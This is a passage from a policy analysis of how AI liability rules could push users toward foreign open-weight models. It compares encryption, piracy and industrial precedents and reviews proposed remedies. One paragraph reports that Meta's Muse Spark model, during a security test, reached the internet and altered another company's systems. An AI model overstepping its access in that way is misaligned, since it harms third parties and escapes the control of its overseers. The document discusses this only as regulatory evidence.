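| 60% | 79 | 80 | 69 | 68 |
| 80% | 79 | 78 | 69 | 62 |

In the middle row, doubling the damage leads the oil company to ship its own oil. Brooks concludes that heavier liability reduces contracting out for any positive q, but the top row doesn't support this. There, the company will probably escape liability, and doubling the damage increases the advantage of hiring the contractor from 6 to 14. In this example, heavier liability makes contracting out less attractive only if q is above 50%.

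The Kepone and tanker cases both fit this model. Allied Chemical's arrangement made sense if it expected Life Sciences to take the blame. The oil companies knew that several states had extended liability to cargo owners, and that the public would blame them for a spill from any ship carrying their oil.

An American developer that set up an assetless company to publish its weights would be in much the same position as the oil companies, and courts could discourage this in the same way. But when a programmer in Ohio downloads a Chinese model because an American one was withheld, no American developer is responsible for the Chinese model. For that kind of leakage, q stays at zero however much liability American developers face. To address it, a law would have to apply to someone else, such as a company that builds the Chinese model into its products.

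### Encryption software

For most of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a military technology and required a licence to export it. American companies often sold a weaker version of their software abroad, while foreign companies could sell strong encryption to the same customers. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) says this showed that US export controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. The count shows that foreign buyers had plenty of alternatives, but it can't measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how many foreign products there would have been without them. Some foreign companies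 may have entered the market because the controls kept American competitors out.

Schneier and colleagues repeated the survey when officials in the United States and Britain were considering mandatory backdoors, which would let investigators read encrypted data. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 600 of the 865 came from a public appeal on Schneier's blog and an early draft of the list, and they found the rest by searching app stores and other lists. They regard the total as a minimum.

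The foreign products seemed about as good as the American ones. Companies everywhere advertised the same published encryption methods, and 44% of the foreign products were free. The substitute does the same job as the original, so k in the leakage calculation is close to 1 for a skilled criminal.

Schneier and colleagues argue that a backdoor law would fail because terrorists and organised criminals would easily switch products, leaving only the careless or lazy ones to be caught. They are probably right about skilled criminals, but they counted products and did not observe anyone switching. They also say that American products were the most widely used, which suggests that most people had not looked for alternatives. The survey is good evidence that substitutes existed, but it does not measure what share of users would switch to them.

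Switching can also be harder for encryption than for AI models, because a messaging app is useful only if the people you want to talk to have it too. Schneier and colleagues reply that a criminal can use a foreign app with accomplices and an American one with everyone else. Someone who wants to run a different open-weight model does not need anyone else to switch.

TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program in the survey, is an especially close parallel to published weights. Its anonymous developers abandoned it in 2014, but the code was public. At least three successors soon existed, in France, Germany and Tanzania, and 182 projects on GitHub contained copies of the original code. No court order against the developers could have removed all of these. Companies could also move, as Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, did in 2014 when it moved its headquarters from the United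 States to Switzerland.

Encryption differs from AI in the cost of making a new product. The mathematics of encryption is in textbooks, and a few good programmers can turn it into a working program, but very few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model. A successor to TrueCrypt could also remain as useful as any newer program, while a modified copy of an old AI model could not remain as useful as newer models. Encryption is therefore a good guide to small models and modified versions of existing ones, but it makes substitutes for an exceptional new model look easier to produce than they are.

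### Blocking pirate websites

British courts have ordered the country's main internet providers to block websites that offer pirated films and television. The courts could have a site blocked even if its operators were anonymous or abroad, because the providers were in Britain. Pirate sites not named in the orders stayed open, and users could get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country.

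In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared three rounds of blocking. Providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. The researchers used a consumer panel's browsing records to compare people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never done so. If the two groups' habits would otherwise have changed in similar ways, the difference between their changes shows the effect of the block.

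Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services. Its users visited other pirate sites more often, and some turned to VPNs. The 2014 round of blocking reduced piracy among affected users and increased their use of legal subscription services by 7% to 12%. The 2013 round had similar results.

A pirated film is the same film whichever site it comes from, and some pirate sites were still open after 2014. Yet finding a new one that worked was apparently enough trouble to persuade some people to pay for Netflix or a similar service. The inconvenience of switching can therefore affect what people do, even when it is small and the substitute is just as good.

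If a single American developer withheld one model among many, the effect would resemble that of blocking The Pirate Bay. A liability law that affected every American developer might have an effect more like that of the later rounds of site blocking, but only if American developers supplied most of the good open-weight models, which they currently do not. Even if they all withdrew, the largest sources of open-weight models would remain, including Kimi and GLM.

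Film piracy also involves repeated visits, so someone who wants to watch something new every week meets the block every week and may eventually give up. A person needs to download a model only once, and can then use it for months without relying on a host that a court could reach. Malicious users are also likely to try harder than people looking for a free film. Both differences suggest that obstacles would deter fewer people from using a substitute model than from using a pirate site.

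### Which case is most like model weights

The table compares the cases on the features that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | How close the substitutes were | Cost of switching | Whether intermediaries were in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lending | Fairly close, since branches served many of the same industries | High: a new lender has to assess the borrower | Little needed: the branches themselves were in Britain |
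| Hazardous industry | Close: a smaller firm did the same work | Moderate: a new contract, and more risk of accidents | Yes: parent companies and cargo owners |
| Encryption | Very close: the same published methods | Low for files and disks, higher for messaging | Hardly: servers in many countries offered downloads |
| Film piracy | Identical films | Low after one block, higher after many | Yes: internet providers |
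| Open weights | Close for most models, but not for one ahead of all others | Low: a download and some adjustment | Partly: hosts and companies that use the models |

Of the four cases, encryption is the best match for open-weight AI. Encryption software and model weights are both files that anyone can copy at almost no cost. Foreign suppliers offer them free, and people can continue to develop them after their authors have disappeared. A person who uses the foreign version usually has no relationship with the domestic supplier who withdrew, so there is no basis for holding that supplier vicariously liable.

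Encryption also has the weakest data. Aiyar and colleagues measured how much lending moved, and Danaher and colleagues measured where users went, but the encryption surveys only counted what was available. The 33% from banking is the most precise figure, but that alone doesn't justify applying it to weights. Banking is a poor match because it has high switching costs and each branch has limited funds, both of which probably reduced leakage.

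The hazardous-industry studies are more useful for predicting how developers within the courts' reach would respond. They suggest that liability can make companies more careful without driving most of the activity to firms that can't pay damages, especially when courts can hold parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. This is a reason to expect less relocation than AI companies threaten, but not to expect users to avoid foreign models they can already download.

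None of the cases closely matches that of an American model well ahead of every open alternative, because in each one a substitute already existed when the rule took effect. The branches were already lending, the foreign encryption was already on sale, and the other pirate sites already had the films. These studies therefore cannot show how much harm a rule prevents while people wait for a substitute to appear.

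## Rules that reach foreign models and the firms that use them

An American court may be unable to make Moonshot pay damages, but it can reach a cloud company that runs Moonshot's Kimi model for customers or a hotel chain that builds Kimi into its booking system. Several proposed laws would make such firms liable for harm caused by a foreign model, or keep the model off the market until its developer accepts some responsibility. Other proposals aim to give users safer American models or to persuade foreign governments to restrain their own developers.

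### A charge at the border

The standard remedy for carbon leakage is a border carbon adjustment, which charges imported goods the carbon price that domestic producers pay. The European Union's version took full effect for steel, cement and several other products in January 2026. Ritz (2022), in *Carbon pricing and industrial competitiveness*, writes a foreign firm's cost per unit as:

Cost = production cost + b × carbon price × emissions per unit

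Here b is 0 without an adjustment and 1 with a full one. If the carbon price is €80 a ton and making a ton of Indian steel emits 2 tons of carbon dioxide, the full charge is €160.

In the earlier example of two steelmakers, the carbon price raised the regulated firm's unit cost from 10 to 25, and its rival expanded from 30 units to 35. If the rival's plant is equally dirty, a full adjustment raises its cost to 25 too. Each firm then makes 25 units, so the rival's output falls instead of rising.

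The AI counterpart would place a charge on a foreign model equal to the damages its developer would expect to pay if courts could reach that developer. Free weights would not in themselves prevent this, because the carbon charge depends on emissions, not on the price of the steel. Finding someone to charge is harder, because a programmer who downloads Kimi does not file a declaration as a steel importer does. Regulators would also need to know the harm per unit of use, which depends on the user at least as much as on the model.

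Customers do pay when a company runs the model for them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the technology around them, so a charge could apply to those sales. If a comparable American model would lead to $10 million in damages over 100 trillion tokens, the charge would be 10 cents per million tokens. That would add 5% to the $2 per million tokens that Alibaba charged overseas users for Qwen3.8-Max. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine would pay nothing, and a high charge could push customers away from hosts that monitor use. The charge also wouldn't affect a gang in another country that uses Kimi to attack a hospital in Ohio.

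### Proof that a tanker owner can pay

Oil shipping offers a closer precedent for liability. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes a ship's owner and operator liable for spills in American waters, whatever flag the ship flies. Any vessel over 300 gross tons must carry proof, usually an insurer's guarantee, that its owner or operator can pay up to the legal limit. For large tankers, the original limit was $1,200 per gross ton, so a ship of 100,000 gross tons needed $120 million of cover. The Coast Guard can turn away or detain a ship without this proof, and victims can claim directly from the guarantor instead of having to pursue an owner's shell company in Liberia.

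In 1994, the insurers that many owners normally used refused to issue the guarantees. New insurers offered cover before the deadline for tankers, and tankers kept coming to the United States. This is another reason to discount threats to abandon the American market, at least when the market is valuable.

A legislature could copy this rule for hosted AI. Alibaba, for example, would have to show that an insurer would pay American victims before it sold access to Qwen in the United States. The rule would be harder to enforce for open weights because, unlike a tanker's oil, they don't have to pass through a port, and someone in Ohio can download them from a server anywhere. A developer that earns nothing from those downloads also has little reason to buy insurance.

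The Act also uses a federal trust fund, financed largely by a tax on oil, to pay spill victims who cannot recover from the shipowner. A levy on AI services could similarly fund payments to people harmed by untraceable models, but it would not deter whoever published the weights.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that has not become law, deals with developers whom courts cannot reach. It would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Developers would include anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for others to use, with no exemption for free products or open weights. The bill would also void terms that unreasonably limit liability, which threatens the disclaimers in open licences. It would therefore create the pressure on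 American developers that causes leakage, but also provide some remedies for it.

One remedy would require a foreign developer to register an agent before making a product available in the United States. The agent, a permanent resident of the country, would accept legal papers for the developer, and the Attorney General would keep a public register of these agents. A developer without an agent could not deploy any AI system in the United States, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the ban.

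This would help a victim start a lawsuit but not necessarily collect any money, because the agent doesn't have to pay the judgment or show that the developer can. The bill sets no fine for failing to register, and anyone uploading a model anonymously would ignore the requirement. The ban also applies only to the foreign developer, so an American company could apparently keep using an unregistered developer's model. Posting weights that Americans can download probably counts as making a product available, though this is not explicit in the bill.

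The rule for deployers is much stronger. If the developer is bankrupt, beyond the court's authority or otherwise out of reach, the court may make the deployer pay what the developer would have owed. The deployer can then seek repayment from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is unreachable. If the developer is in court and can pay, and the deployer has not misused or substantially modified the product, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case.

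This gives companies a reason to choose models from reachable developers. Suppose a hotel chain is choosing between an American and a Chinese model for its booking assistant. Either model would cause expected damages of $50,000 a year, and the American one costs $30,000 a year more to use, partly because its developer has to cover those damages. Without the deployer rule, the hotel chain picks the Chinese model. Under the rule, it would have to pay the $50,000 itself if it used the Chinese model, so the American model is $20,000 a year cheaper overall.

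The deployer rule would mainly reduce accidents. In the earlier example, where total leakage was 108%, accidents with the Chinese model accounted for 36 units of harm and misuse for 72. If the rule halved the accidents, leakage would fall to 90%. The rule would do almost nothing about misuse, because a criminal who runs Kimi at home counts as a deployer under the bill but was already liable for the crime.

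Small firms may find the rule harsh, since they could owe damages for a design flaw they had no way to detect. Some would buy insurance or pay for an American model. Others might have too few assets for the threat of damages to deter them, and a company could set up such a firm deliberately, much as Allied Chemical handed Kepone production to Life Sciences.

A broader draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn also contains a special rule for deployers and a register of foreign developers' agents.

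### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the person can claim from a company that stores and ships the product. A distributor can also become liable if it fails to identify one of these parties, or its own supplier, within a month.

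The directive's chain of liability works well for an imported toaster, because somebody in Europe brought it in, but a free download from a Chinese server may have no importer or distributor. The directive also doesn't require a foreign manufacturer to appoint a European representative. The EU's AI Act does require this of foreign developers of general-purpose models, but it exempts those whose models are open-source unless the models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, and Kimi K3.1 Pro very probably exceeds that threshold. Its developer, Moonshot, should therefore have a European representative, but the developer of a smaller open model may not need one.

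The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software may well not protect Alibaba, which publishes Qwen partly to sell cloud services. Models whose licences restrict large commercial users may not qualify as free and open-source software. A hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model has a much better claim to the exemption.

The exemption does not protect a company that builds the free model into its own product. If a German firm sells a medical app based on Qwen and a fault in the model injures a patient, the firm is liable as the app's manufacturer. This has much the same effect as the American deployer rule, but covers fewer cases. The directive does not cover a company that uses Qwen only to sort its own email, because that company has not put a product on the market. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, some property damage and the loss of private data,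 so a company whose network an attacker shuts down gets nothing under the directive.

The directive also excludes models that were on the market before it applied. The AI LEAD Act would cover any lawsuit begun after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. This would help more victims, but it could not make developers take more care over weights they had already released.

### A model bill for American states

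The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a bill that any American state could adopt. It covers models that can perform several kinds of cognitive task and could cause death or other serious harm without meaningful human control. The bill treats such a model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. It applies to open weights more explicitly than the other proposals do, because it lists developers who release weights among the manufacturers.

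An open-weight developer would also lose a likely defence. Manufacturers can usually escape liability if someone else substantially altered the product, but the model bill rules out this defence for changes that the developer should have known the release would enable. Developers know that users remove safeguards, so they could hardly call this unforeseeable. A court would also consider whether the developer monitored the model after release and could update or withdraw it, but developers cannot do any of this with downloaded copies. The bill would therefore put strong pressure on American developers to withhold weights.

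To limit the resulting leakage, the bill extends liability to distributors, including companies that host a model in the course of business. If the model is defective, a victim can recover from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and the defendants can divide the damages among themselves. The definition of a developer includes companies under common day-to-day management, which should stop an American firm from escaping liability by publishing through a foreign affiliate.

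The bill covers harm to a state's residents, as well as models that people access from within the state. But a state cannot give its courts power over a foreign company merely by declaring that its law applies. The Constitution limits which defendants a court can summon, and a Chinese court would have to agree to enforce a judgment against a Chinese developer. An American company that hosts the model is easier to sue, though it would probably invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. Nobody knows whether that protection extends to model weights.

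### The federal drafts of late 2026

The main frontier-safety bills in Congress rely more on inspection and blocking powers than on liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators can work inside Meta but not inside a foreign developer such as Moonshot, so without a rule for imported models these powers would mostly constrain American releases.

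The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could cover an agent that breaks into another company's network by mistake, but it would not obviously cover a break-in that a criminal told the agent to carry out. Such misuse is the larger worry with open weights. The bill would also set civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Penalties, like damages, would be hard to collect from a developer with no American assets.

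*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would increase the pressure on developers within the law's reach, so such a draft would need something like the AI LEAD Act's deployer rule to limit leakage.

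The original FRONTIER Act set requirements that varied with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. This spares small companies unnecessary paperwork, but a small team can remove the safeguards from a very large model, so a law based only on developer size would miss a common source of dangerous copies.

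### Duties on hosts and clouds

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse, though how much they can do depends on the service. Hugging Face can delete a model or refuse anonymous uploads, but it cannot see what people do with a model after they download it. A company that runs Kimi for customers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. A cloud provider that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer is running.

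Duties on cloud providers would affect the largest models most. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro takes at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which most criminals would have to rent. They could rent from a foreign cloud, but having to do so would be another obstacle. Small models run on a laptop, so these duties would not affect them.

Hosts would also struggle to recognise modified copies. An August 2026 letter supporting American open weights, published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace. A host could compare an uploaded file with known weights, which should catch a renamed copy but may miss a heavily retrained one.

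Full liability might lead hosts to delete every powerful open-weight model, including American ones that security teams use, because a platform earns very little from any one free download. Requiring hosts to remove particular models after an official notice would avoid much of this. The notice would have to go to most large hosts at once, because users could otherwise switch hosts, as British pirates did when internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay. Even then, Alibaba's hosting platform in China would stay open.

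### When only the downstream firm has a duty

Making deployers responsible could have an unwanted effect on developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts its model. The developer first sets the model's level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. The two share revenue that rises with the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is proportional to the square of the safety improvement it makes.

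In their simplest version, which has no separate measure of performance, the profits are:

Developer's profit = share × r × final safety − c₀ × (developer's improvement)²

Specialist's profit = (1 − share) × r × final safety − c₁ × (specialist's improvement)²

Here r is revenue per unit of safety. Suppose r is 4, the two split revenue equally and both cost constants are 1. Without regulation, each improves safety by 1, so the final level is 2.

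Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.8. If the developer does nothing, the specialist must still reach 1.8 alone. The developer's half of the revenue then falls from 4 to 3.6, but the developer saves its entire cost of 1, so it stops investing. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's improvement | Specialist's improvement | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
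|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.8 from the specialist only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| 1.1 from the developer and 2.2 from the specialist | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

In the last row, rules for both firms make the product safer and leave both better off. Each firm would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rules guarantee that it can. A rule for the specialist alone backfires here only if the required level is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by continuing to invest, and above 2, the product is safer than it was before the rule.

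The AI LEAD Act avoids this problem when both firms are in court, because it holds the developer responsible for its own defects. But when courts can't reach the developer, only the deployer has an enforceable duty. A Chinese developer that sells services to American companies might then leave more of the safety work to them.

The effect is probably weaker when the weights are free. Moonshot gets no share of what an American firm earns from a downloaded copy of Kimi, so a duty on that firm gives Moonshot little new reason to cut its own safety work. Laufer and colleagues also model a single developer, whereas a real deployer can choose a model from a rival developer with a better safety record, and the deployer rule gives it a reason to do so.

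### Export controls

The Commerce Department's January 2025 export rule on model weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluded open ones, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* explains that nobody can practically contain weights after publication and that the department is not enforcing the rule.

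Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A hosted model has an obvious one. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. A similar letter to Moonshot could not disable copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

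The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that a country cannot easily sustain such a restriction while similar models are available elsewhere. But Anthropic had also agreed to extra safeguards, so competition from other models may not have been the main reason for the reversal. It is also legally unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, an issue raised on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

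Applying such controls to American open weights would not reduce leakage. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check users' identities, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse in the United States. Like liability, the controls would also leave a gap for Chinese developers to fill.

Controls on chips are more promising because they apply before a foreign model exists and can delay its release. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed combining tighter chip controls with action against large-scale copying of models and mandatory tests for powerful ones. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises these proposals and objects that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated users from getting advanced capabilities. Anthropic does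 stand to gain from weaker competition from open models. But even a temporary delay can be useful, and chip controls are the only measure here that directly slows the training of foreign substitutes.

### A safety review as the price of market access

The Trump administration runs a safety review for powerful AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the government had not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. In August, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) said that the review apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy wants every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to pass a review before it enters the American market. Under his proposal, companies could not legally offer or use a dangerous model that failed.

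MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He argues that it would be strange if that decision exempted the newer model from the same tests.

Critics reply that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them. This answer is weak, since a company can refuse to fine-tune its closed model or cancel a customer's account. A better answer is that reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed and fail it if it can build serious cyberweapons.

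The other objection is that private copies would survive a ban. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, both of which a ban can reach. People could still share the model covertly, but ordinary companies would not use it.

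He is right about ordinary companies, and that would prevent many accidents. His argument is less convincing for determined criminals, because one person with a copy of the weights can supply thousands of others at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a gun. The ban may also come too late, because Moonshot can publish a model without waiting for American approval, and reviewers may start work only after people have downloaded it. A three-week review would give anyone who expects a ban that long to save a copy.

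A ban on publication might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they describe restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, which is a government ban imposed before publication. Courts rarely allow prior restraints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. Damages awarded after an injury are less vulnerable to this objection, though they could still discourage publication.

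### Encouraging American releases

The opposite approach is to help reachable developers publish more. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that shutting down American open releases would redirect users to Chinese models. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose a trade to prevent this. Leading AI companies want an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats without breaking competition law. In return, each would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

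The companies do have something to gain. Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter them from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when doing so would clearly help. Users would also gain, because they could plan around future American models. Amazon, Meta and Reflection have all published strong models since October without such a deal, but nothing commits them to publishing their next ones.

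This resembles the other main remedy for carbon leakage, giving vulnerable industries some of their pollution permits free. A border adjustment raises foreign firms' costs, while free permits can lower domestic firms' costs. Ritz shows that domestic firms produce more under a full border adjustment than under free permits if the leakage rate exceeds the share of their marginal carbon cost that the free permits cover. For example, if leakage is 75% and permits cover half of that cost, domestic firms would prefer the border adjustment. Nobody can impose a border charge on a private download, so encouraging domestic supply may be more practical for AI, even where leakage is high.

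The proposal does not protect developers from lawsuits by victims, so a company could be committed to publishing a model every year while its lawyers warned against it. Congress could reduce this conflict by letting developers cite a successful evaluation as evidence of reasonable care, without making them immune.

More American releases can also increase harm. Suppose Chinese open-weight models would cause 100 units of harm, and a new American model attracts 40% of their use. If the American model is 20% less dangerous per use, total harm falls to 92. But suppose it also attracts new users who would otherwise have done no harm. If they add use equal to 10% of the original total, harm returns to 100, and any more new use would raise it further. Criminals would be the last to switch to a safer model, so most of the benefit would come from fewer accidents.

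### Agreements with other governments

MacCarthy recognises that American law cannot easily reach offshore companies and computers, so he proposes cooperation with China. Beijing, unlike an American court, can stop Moonshot from publishing a model. He notes that the two countries already work together against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and thinks they could also cooperate on narrow technical risks from AI. In his view, the United States would have more leverage if Chinese developers had to meet US safety rules to enter the American market.

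An agreement on all open-weight models seems unlikely, because the Chinese government wants its models to spread. A narrower agreement on biological weapons or hacking is more plausible. Goldsmith argues for cooperation on biosecurity in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, and China's draft export controls already single out AI that generates malicious code. Each government could promise to test its developers' strongest models for dangerous abilities in these areas and to stop the release of any that exceeded an agreed limit.

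Such a promise would be easier to check than a limit on secret training, because everyone can see when a developer publishes weights. The release could not be undone, but the other government could suspend its side of the agreement. Developers in third countries could still publish, so France and other countries with strong AI companies would eventually have to join. No agreement would remove copies already on people's computers.

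The table compares the remedies across the main ways foreign models can replace American ones. The last column covers American developers that move abroad or publish through a foreign affiliate.

| Remedy | Companies build foreign models into products | Customers use foreign models through a host | People run downloaded copies privately | American developers publish from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
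| Border charge | Only if they pay a host | Yes, through the host | No | Only for hosted use |
| Proof of ability to pay | Only if they use a hosted service | Yes | No | Only for hosted services |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, the deployer pays | Probably, if the host runs the model | Almost no effect | Partly, through deployers |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, for products they sell | Partly | Rarely | Partly, through importers and product makers |
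| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Yes | Yes, unless Section 230 protects the host | Only by discouraging hosts from offering downloads | Yes, for affiliates under the same management |
| Duties on hosts and clouds | Partly | Yes | Only for models too large to run at home | Partly |
| Chip export controls | Delay new models | Delay new models | Delay new models | Make moving harder |
| Safety review for market access | Yes | Yes | Makes copies harder to find | Yes, for sales in the United States |
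| Safe harbour for American releases | Offers an alternative | Offers an alternative | Offers an alternative, which criminals may ignore | Slightly reduces the motive to move |
| International agreement | Yes, for future models it covers | Yes, for future models it covers | Yes for future models, no for existing copies | Yes, if the new host country has joined |
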